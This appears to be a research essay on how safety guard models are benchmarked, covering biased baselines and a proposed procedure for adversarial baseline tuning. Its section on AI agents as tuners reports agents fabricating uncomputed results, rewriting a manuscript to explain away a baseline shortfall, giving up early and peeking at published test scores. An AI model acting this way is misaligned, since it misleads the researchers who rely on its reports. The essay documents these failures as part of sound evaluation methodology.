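GuardBench and *Poly-Guard* both report F1 and leave out the AU-PRC. *Poly-Guard* argues that some commercial services don't return scores, and that a guard's word probabilities may not be calibrated, so a score of 0.8 may not mean an 80% chance of harm. The first reason is sound, but the second is weaker because the AU-PRC depends only on the order of the scores.

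NVIDIA has the clearest commercial interest, with four of the 15 models that Artificial Analysis tested (own count). Artificial Analysis writes that it did the analysis "independently as per our standard practice", but it doesn't explain what the partnership involved. NVIDIA may have paid for the work, suggested test sets or seen the results early, or it may have done none of these.

A sponsor could influence a comparison without changing any scores, by affecting the choice of metric and datasets before testing begins. In the survival study, those choices mattered most. Artificial Analysis used three public datasets, scored only users' prompts and also ranked the guards by speed. These choices are reasonable for a buyer, but different ones might have favoured another company.

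The guards also differed in how much they depended on the tester's wording. All four NVIDIA models ran with their built-in template or a prompt that NVIDIA had published. Artificial Analysis had to write the safety policy or the whole prompt for six models from OpenAI, IBM and Google. Poor wording could have lowered the results of those six models, but not of NVIDIA's.

The published prompts protect against bias better than the statement of independence does. Anyone who suspects that the policy for ShieldGemma was too weak can write another and test it on the same public test sets. Readers of the other three evaluations would first have to guess more about the setup.

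### A neutral test with debatable settings

Harsh and colleagues had no guard of their own in the comparison, but several of their choices are open to question. Their benchmark combines 79,331 texts from four datasets, and all 35,938 safe texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentences from the web. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often a guard blocks harmless questions to a chatbot, which most companies would want to know. They acknowledge that using a single source of safe texts may bias their results.

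The labels for RealToxicityPrompts come from Perspective, another classifier, which rates how toxic a text is. The team labelled a text unsafe if its highest rating was above 0.5. About 56% of the texts have ratings between 0.4 and 0.6 (own calculation), so many of the guards' "errors" are borderline cases where their output differs from Perspective's. The ratings also average the toxicity of a prompt and its continuation. If the guards received only the prompt, some labels depended on text that wasn't in their input.

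The team defends the cut-off of 0.5 by arguing that F1 peaks there. In its own table, F1 peaks at 0.4 for each of the five leading guards. Qwen3Guard's F1 is 0.822 at 0.4 and 0.756 at 0.5. A peak wouldn't justify the cut-off anyway, because lowering the cut-off labels more of the texts unsafe, and that alone tends to raise F1.

RealToxicityPrompts supplies 73% of the unsafe texts, so it largely determines the ranking by recall. EthicalEye, a small classifier trained to detect toxic language, ranks third of the 14 guards by recall on this source but 13th on BeaverTails. The team concludes that the rankings are consistent across sources, which is roughly true of the leading language models but clearly not of EthicalEye.

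The 24.86% recall of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard depends on instructions that Harsh and colleagues don't print. They call these "NIST category-specific policy prompts", after a risk framework from the US standards agency. The framework wouldn't help readers reconstruct the prompts, because the team defined the eight categories of harm itself.

It is also unclear whether the guard checked each text against all eight categories or only one. If it checked only one, it could correctly pass a threatening text under a policy about profanity and still be marked wrong. The guard caught 81% of the HarmBench requests, so it worked to some extent, but it caught only 20% of the unsafe web sentences. This low recall could come from the model, the policy or Perspective's labels. Rerunning the guard with a published policy that covers all eight categories would help to separate these causes.

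The team gave GuardReasoner a simplified prompt that asked for a one-word verdict, although its developers had trained it to reason first. The paper reports that GuardReasoner caught 51.1% of unsafe texts, which means it missed 48.9%, but another table lists its misses as 39.0%. Both figures can be correct if about a fifth of the unsafe texts produced no readable verdict and the team left those texts out when calculating the 51.1% (own calculation). The HarmBench recall of 0.9898 supports this, because it equals 97 out of 98 and can't result from all 103 requests.

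GuardReasoner came tenth in this ranking and WildGuard third, whereas GuardReasoner's own paper ranks GuardReasoner above WildGuard. The outsider's result probably reflects the prompt more than the guard, so it doesn't deserve the extra trust that an outsider's result normally would. A competitor that runs a guard as its makers intended, as *REALGUARD* seems to have done with GuardReasoner, can measure it better than a neutral tester that doesn't.

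Outsiders may also miss warning signs. Qwen3Guard had the highest overall recall but caught only 84 of the 154 requests from StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden questions, while five other guards caught all of them (own calculation from the reported recall). The team attributes this to "dataset-specific biases" and describes no further check.

### Where two outside tests agree

If two outside tests use different data and still rank the same guards in a similar order, that order is more credible. GuardBench and *Poly-Guard* test 11 of the same guards, assuming that similar names refer to the same versions, but they use very different data. GuardBench combines existing safety datasets, while *Poly-Guard* uses new examples that language models wrote based on more than 150 policies from areas such as law, finance and social media.

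The table shows each guard's average F1, with its rank among the 11 in brackets (own calculation). The GuardBench figure averages scores on English prompts and responses, and the *Poly-Guard* figure averages the 12 columns of the paper's main results table.

| Guard | GuardBench | *Poly-Guard* |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 5B | 86.8 (1) | 74.7 (2) |
| MD-Judge, first version | 86.0 (2) | 3.6 (11) |
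| Granite Guardian 3B | 85.9 (3) | 76.5 (1) |
| Aegis Defensive | 81.9 (4) | 70.7 (3) |
| Aegis Permissive | 81.0 (5) | 53.6 (5) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 80.2 (6) | 57.8 (4) |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.9 (7) | 44.1 (7) |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 77.6 (8) | 48.3 (6) |
| Llama Guard | 74.5 (9) | 26.4 (8) |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 71.0 (10) | 6.1 (10) |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 69.3 (11) | 24.0 (9) |

The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.55 for all 11 guards. If MD-Judge is left out and the other ten are ranked again, it is 0.95, because none of them moves by more than one place (own calculation). But the scores differ between the tests. Llama Guard's F1, for example, falls from 74.5 to 26.4, probably because many of the professional rules in *Poly-Guard* lie outside the harms it was trained to detect.

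MD-Judge's fall from second place to last looks like the result of a set-up error in *Poly-Guard*. The first version of MD-Judge caught fewer than 2% of the unsafe items in nine of the 12 columns, while the second version averaged an F1 of 74.4. A wrong template, or a parser that couldn't read the first version's verdicts, would explain this more simply than a lack of training on the new topics. Lack of training could explain a low score, but hardly one this low on social media posts, where every Llama Guard model scored above 30. Running the first version on a few familiar safety prompts with the same code would settle the question.

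Outside tests also help explain why ShieldGemma 2B caught only 6% of HarmBench prompts in the GuardReasoner paper. The 2B and 9B models score almost the same on GuardBench's English prompts (77.2 and 77.4), and they were also close in Google's own tests. Harsh and colleagues found that the 2B model caught 82% of their 103 HarmBench requests, even though they used its plain "Yes" or "No" answers rather than a specially chosen threshold. Their selection left out cybercrime and several other topics, which probably made the test easier for ShieldGemma. Even so, a default threshold alone now seems unlikely to explain the 6%, and the wording or number of the safety rules is now a more likely explanation.

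## Ways to make baselines strong

Adversarial baseline tuning gives the job of tuning the baseline to someone who gains if it wins, within limits fixed in advance. In most of the comparisons described so far, the people who set up the baseline stood to gain if it lost. A neutral tester doesn't have that incentive, but also has little reason to search hard for the baseline's best settings. Psychologists have a similar practice called adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design an experiment together and agree beforehand what each result would mean.

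### Contests that already use parts of the idea

*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes the first two rounds of MLPerf Training, a contest that measures how fast computer systems train standard neural networks. Each entrant configured its own system, so no competitor could set it up badly. Entrants in the "closed" division had to train the same model in the same way and could change only a short list of settings. The organisers kept the list short partly to be fair to entrants with little computing power.

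While reviewers checked the entries before the results came out, an entrant could copy another entrant's settings and resubmit, as long as it changed nothing else. This "hyperparameter borrowing" improved several entries, and some settings worked even on a different type of chip. Teams that publish guards could adopt a similar rule and allow the baseline every adjustment they allow their own guard. The Qwen team, which used Qwen3Guard's better mode on each test set, would then have had to choose a threshold for PolyGuard on each set too.

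*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* sets out the rules of a second contest, AlgoPerf, which compares the algorithms that train neural networks. Each entrant supplies a search space, the range of values to try for each setting, and the organisers draw the same number of trials from every entrant's space. The original rules allowed 20 trials and repeated the search five times, with the median as the result. The organisers freeze all entries before randomly drawing some of the test tasks. The rules forbid entries that detect a particular task and look up stored settings for it.

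A comparison can be unfair even when every method gets the same number of tuning trials, because one method's search space may be poor. It therefore matters that the entrant chooses the search space. The AlgoPerf team tuned AdamW with a narrow search space and with a broad one that contained it. With 20 trials each, the narrow space gave better results on all eight tasks. On one image task, the error rate was 22.0% with the narrow space and 23.6% with the broad one. Both spaces look reasonable, so an author could weaken a baseline this way without noticing.

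The baseline and the new method should also be tuned for the same goal. The AlgoPerf team trained an image model with two schedules, one 25% longer than the other, and got nearly the same error. A researcher who used the longer run from an old paper as the baseline, then tuned a new method for speed, could report a speedup that came only from the schedule. Likewise, a guard tuned for F1 shouldn't be compared with one tuned for recall at a low false-positive rate.

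*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results of AlgoPerf, whose organisers had by then cut the trials from 20 to five. Only 6 of the 15 entries on the two leaderboards beat the organisers' tuned baselines (own count). In the survey by Boulesteix and colleagues, none of the 43 papers that introduced a method found it worse than existing ones. Strong baselines explain only part of this contrast, because contests publish losing results and journals seldom do. The best AlgoPerf entry was still about 28% faster than its baseline, so a strong baseline didn't hide real progress.

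The Netflix Prize shows how far rival teams can improve an old method when they have a reason to. According to *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, early versions of plain matrix factorisation had an error of about 0.93, and later ones reached 0.8985. The later figure comes from a slightly easier set of ratings, which accounts for about 0.007 of the drop. The remaining improvement of about 0.025 came from better set-up and training, and is more than twice the progress the contest's leaders made with all methods between the 2007 and 2008 prizes (own calculation).

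### The procedure, step by step

For a guard model, adversarial baseline tuning could work as follows.

1. The authors name the baseline that matters most for their claim, and a tuner who gains if it wins.
2. Both sides agree on what the tuner may change, such as the prompt, the wording of the policy, the threshold and the way a program reads the answers. They also set a limit on time per query. The baseline's weights stay fixed, since further training would turn it into a different model.
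3. The tuner first reproduces at least one score that the baseline's makers published, to show that the installation works.
4. Both sides get the same validation data, the same metric and the same number of trials. One trial is a full pass over the validation data with one prompt and policy.
5. Both sides freeze their systems, and a third person runs each of them once on test data that neither side has seen. The baseline's default version runs too.
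6. The authors publish every configuration that either side tried, with its validation score.

Most of these steps are already used somewhere. MLPerf and AlgoPerf both limit what entrants may change, AlgoPerf freezes entries before drawing hidden tasks, and MLPerf publishes code and training logs. Hoover and colleagues checked their installation of WildGuard against its published scores. The proposal is to combine the steps in an ordinary paper and to find someone motivated to tune a baseline that nobody has entered, a job that even AlgoPerf left to its organisers.

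The budget in step 4 leaves out the months that authors spend developing their method. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* acknowledges that this effort is nearly impossible to measure, but argues that the effort does no harm if the method also works on new tasks. Hidden test data therefore matters more than an exact count of trials.

### Who should do the tuning

| Tuner | Reason to try hard | Main weakness |
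|---|---|---|
| The baseline's owner | Its own system looks better | May not reply, or may have moved on to a newer model |
| A rival team | The new method looks weaker | May know the baseline no better than the authors do |
| A paid outsider | A bonus for each point gained on hidden data | Costs money and needs time to learn the system |
| An AI agent | Only its instructions | May stop early or report false results |

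The owner is usually the best choice. Even a brief review, in which the authors send the owner their set-up and validation scores before the final test, could catch the worst errors. Google's team would surely have questioned an F1 of 6.9 for a model that had scored 70.4 in the team's own tests. The review should come before the freeze, because an owner who sees the final result first can always find some fault with the set-up.

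A rival's incentive is less clear. The makers of a third guard would like the new one to look weaker, but a stronger baseline could also make their own product look worse. Rivals would be more willing if they could publish the result. *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning* (Sodhani, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2020) describes neglected baseline tuning as a symptom of poor incentives and argues that people who repeat others' work need recognition for it. Such work can now go to NeurIPS, which made its reproducibility challenge an official track in 2026. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* invites studies that test published claims, including ones that use AI.

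If an outsider is paid to strengthen a baseline, any bonus should depend on the hidden test score, since a bonus for validation scores would reward overfitting. A flat fee would keep the outsider neutral but give them little reason to work hard. Neutral researchers can still set up a baseline badly, as Harsh and colleagues did when they gave GuardReasoner an unsuitable prompt.

### AI agents as tuners

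An AI agent could tune dozens of baselines, which no human would have time for. The closest evidence comes from studies of whether agents can reproduce published results. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, with a fixed target and computing budget for each. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers released with code, data and trained weights. The best rate was 27% when the weights were missing and 15% when the code was missing. Many guard models are released with all three, which puts them in the easiest group. None of the four agents used a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the best available agents would probably do better.

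People also often fail to reproduce papers. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* describes how one researcher tried to reproduce 255 papers and succeeded with 162. The papers and the standard of success were different, so this doesn't show that people are better at reproducing papers.

Failed attempts in the RECLAIM study used only 29% of their computing budget on average. An agent that tunes a baseline may also give up early, so the rules should require it to use all its trials. The most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 runs, was building the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. Step 3 of the procedure guards against this.

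More effort may also produce better baselines. In a nine-task follow-up in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, a single attempt by an agent recovered on average 88% of the deep model's advantage, and five hours of repeated attempts recovered 96%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the agents with more time could also read documentation that often included the deep model's score. In two of the five-hour attempts, the agent used published scores to estimate how well it was doing on the test. Whoever tunes a baseline therefore shouldn't see the new system's score until the baseline is final.

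An agent's own account of its results is not enough to verify them. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) reports that agents trying to reproduce 15 papers made up results in three runs. In two of those runs, the agent couldn't finish training and reported plausible numbers that it had never computed.

*Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests agents on open research problems, includes a log of a subtler failure. When an agent's baseline fell short of the required score, the agent rewrote the manuscript to call the gap "disclosed under-convergence" and to argue that the conclusions didn't depend on closing it. Human authors do this too, but a baseline tuner must not do it. Across the study, 114 of 135 AI-written papers had integrity defects, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026).

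The remedy is to ignore the agent's report and compute every score from the frozen configuration. Salunkhe and colleagues did something similar, using a second model to trace each number to the run that produced it, recompute some results from saved outputs, and give a score of zero if the agent had copied a number from the paper. Its judgments of which papers the agents had reproduced agreed fairly well with those of human graders (F1 of 0.82).

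Using several agents to tune a baseline would also help. In a 2026 challenge, Hugging Face and AlphaXiv asked participants with coding agents to test the main claims of papers from the ICML conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that independent teams got conflicting results for 242 of the 2,226 papers examined, and that some claimed refutations were wrong. Conflicts are easier to resolve in baseline tuning, because if two agents return different settings, researchers can keep the settings that do better on validation data. But if neither agent improves the baseline, that is only weak evidence that nobody could.

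### A comparison from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to claim that its new guard beats an older one. All the numbers here are invented. The hidden test has 2,000 texts, 500 of them harmful. The team first runs the older guard as installed, using the sample prompt from its documentation, and gets an F1 of 70. Its own guard gets 79. A typical paper would stop here and report a 9-point lead.

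This team instead asks the older guard's owner to tune it, with 50 trials on validation data. The owner restores the template used in training, which raises the validation score from 70 to 74. A new threshold then raises it to 77, and a parser that can read incomplete answers raises it to 78. The team also gets 50 trials to tune its own guard. Once both guards are frozen, a colleague runs the default and tuned versions of each on the hidden test.

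| System | F1 on the hidden test | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Older guard, default | 70 | 66.8 to 73.2 |
| Older guard, tuned by its owner | 77 | 74.1 to 79.9 |
| New guard, default | 75 | 72.1 to 77.9 |
| New guard, tuned by its authors | 79 | 76.2 to 81.8 |

The tuned older guard scores 1 point less than it did on validation data, which is normal after picking the best of 50 trials.

Comparing these intervals with each other would exaggerate the uncertainty about the differences between systems, because all the systems were tested on the same texts and make errors on many of the same ones. The next table gives intervals for the differences, assuming each pair of systems disagrees on 160 to 180 of the 2,000 texts (own calculation).

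| Comparison | Lead of the new guard | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New tuned, older default | 9 | 6.4 to 11.6 |
| Both default | 5 | 2.4 to 7.6 |
| Both tuned | 2 | −0.5 to 4.5 |
| Both tuned, on 8,000 texts with the same scores | 2 | 0.7 to 3.3 |

The 9-point lead is statistically solid, but it comes from comparing a tuned system with an untuned one, and 7 of the 9 points are due to the older guard's set-up. The team can still claim that its guard works better as installed, by about 5 points, but not yet that it detects harm better when both guards are well configured. A test four times as large would support the second claim if the scores stayed the same, though the lead would be only 2 points.

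The 2,000-text result is still useful because it suggests that the new guard is at worst about half a point behind the tuned older one. If the new guard is also much faster, many companies should prefer it. To show that a new training method caused the improvement, the team would need a matched control as well as the larger test.

### What to disclose when the full procedure is too expensive

Many papers compare a new guard with 20 others, and nobody will run the full procedure for all of them. The following details would fit in an appendix table with one row per baseline.

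| Item | What the paper should give | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the score | Copied, supplied by the owner or newly measured, and from which paper if copied | GuardReasoner's table mixes copied and new scores without marking them |
| Version | Model name and size, and the date of the queries for an online service | Google's "GPT-4" row seems to combine two versions |
| Prompt | The full text, and whether it is the maker's, altered or new | WildGuard's rewritten questions on DynaBench |
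| Policy | The full rules, and how many the guard sees at once | ShieldGemma with one rule or six |
| Threshold | The value or mode, and the data used to choose it | Qwen3Guard's better mode on each test |
| Output handling | The treatment of unreadable answers, refusals and middle labels, with counts | Gemini's 103 invalid answers in the AdaGuard tests |
| Training overlap | Which systems trained on data from the same source as the test | DynaGuard on DynaBench |
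| Tuning budget | The number of configurations tried for each system, including the authors' own | Few papers report it |

A table like this lets readers see which scores to distrust and gives a later team enough detail to rerun the baselines, though it doesn't make any baseline stronger. Authors can fill it in from their own records, so it takes a few hours at most. If they can't fill in a row, readers should treat that baseline's score as unknown.

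Authors may also fill in the disclosure table carelessly. Major machine learning conferences already have reproducibility checklists, but Iversen, Nasri and colleagues write in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* that reviewers rarely verify them. Their AI system audited 100 NeurIPS papers. It could retrieve code for 87 of them, and in only 8 cases it found the code behind every result it traced. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the discrepancies it reported and judged 1.7% incorrect. A similar system could compare the prompt and threshold in a disclosure table with those in the released code, but it couldn't detect trials the authors ran and didn't report.

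### Objections

Small groups may not be able to afford any of these methods. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes an audit of leading ICML papers. The median cost of fully reproducing a paper was about $8,900, and 17 papers cost more than $100,000 each to reproduce. Scoring one AlgoPerf entry took about 3,500 hours on a machine with eight GPUs.

Guards take much less compute to tune because tuning them involves no training. Running 50 trials on 2,000 validation texts requires 100,000 queries, which would take about an hour at GuardReasoner-8B's reported 36 milliseconds per query (own calculation). If the raw outputs and probabilities are saved, testing more thresholds or parsers requires no new queries.

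Tuning baselines mainly takes staff time. A small group can save time by tuning only the one or two baselines its main claim depends on. But it has to choose them from untuned scores, and a guard that scores poorly because it is badly configured could be the strongest competitor once tuned. Setting a threshold for every guard first is quick and would reduce the risk of overlooking that guard, but not remove it.

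Someone tuning a baseline might also overfit it, for example by writing a prompt full of hints about the validation texts. Testing on hidden data removes most of the benefit of overfitting. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* points out that the Netflix Prize kept half of its test ratings private, and the public and private rankings differed only slightly after years of attempts. That contest had far more data than a typical guard test, so the result may not carry over.

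If the hidden data comes from the same source as the validation set, tuning can still raise the score by fitting the annotators' labelling habits, which wouldn't help users elsewhere. AlgoPerf uses a better approach, drawing new tasks after the freeze. A guard paper could do the same by picking a second test set at random from a list agreed beforehand. However, new guards often train on data from the same source as the test, so letting the baseline learn the same labelling habits can make a comparison fairer.

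Closed systems are harder to use as baselines because their owners can change or withdraw them. Huxiu reports that some papers in the ICML audit depended on public models that were no longer available. Authors can run every system in the same week, record the version and date, and publish the raw outputs. Readers can then apply another threshold, parser or set of labels to those outputs, but they can't try another prompt. A claim to beat a closed system therefore applies only to the version tested and the prompts tried at the time.

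Some owners won't answer, and others may delay because they expect to lose the comparison. A fixed deadline of perhaps four weeks would keep them from holding up a paper. After that, a rival team or an AI agent could take over, and the authors would report that the owner had not replied. The substitute would lack any knowledge the owner never wrote down. It could still do well without it, since Melis and colleagues greatly improved the LSTM without having invented it. But one of the MovieLens researchers had helped develop some of the old methods they reran, and that experience may have contributed to their results.

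The strongest objection is that many users run the defaults. In the example above, they would get the score of 70, whatever an expert could achieve. To address this, AlgoPerf runs a separate competition for algorithms that need no tuning by the user. Kasimbeg and colleagues report that its winner was about 10% faster than the baseline from the tuned competition on the seven tasks that both completed. A method can therefore be valuable because it works well without tuning, and a comparison of only tuned methods would miss that.

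However, defaults rarely suit every use. For each of four training algorithms, the AlgoPerf team tried 100 settings on eight tasks. Every setting was at least 17% worse than the best available one on at least one task. A guard's default threshold has the same problem when platforms have different rules. Papers should therefore compare default with default and tuned with tuned, and state in the abstract which comparison a quoted lead comes from. If the two comparisons have different winners, the better choice depends on whether the buyer has labelled examples and someone to tune the system with them.
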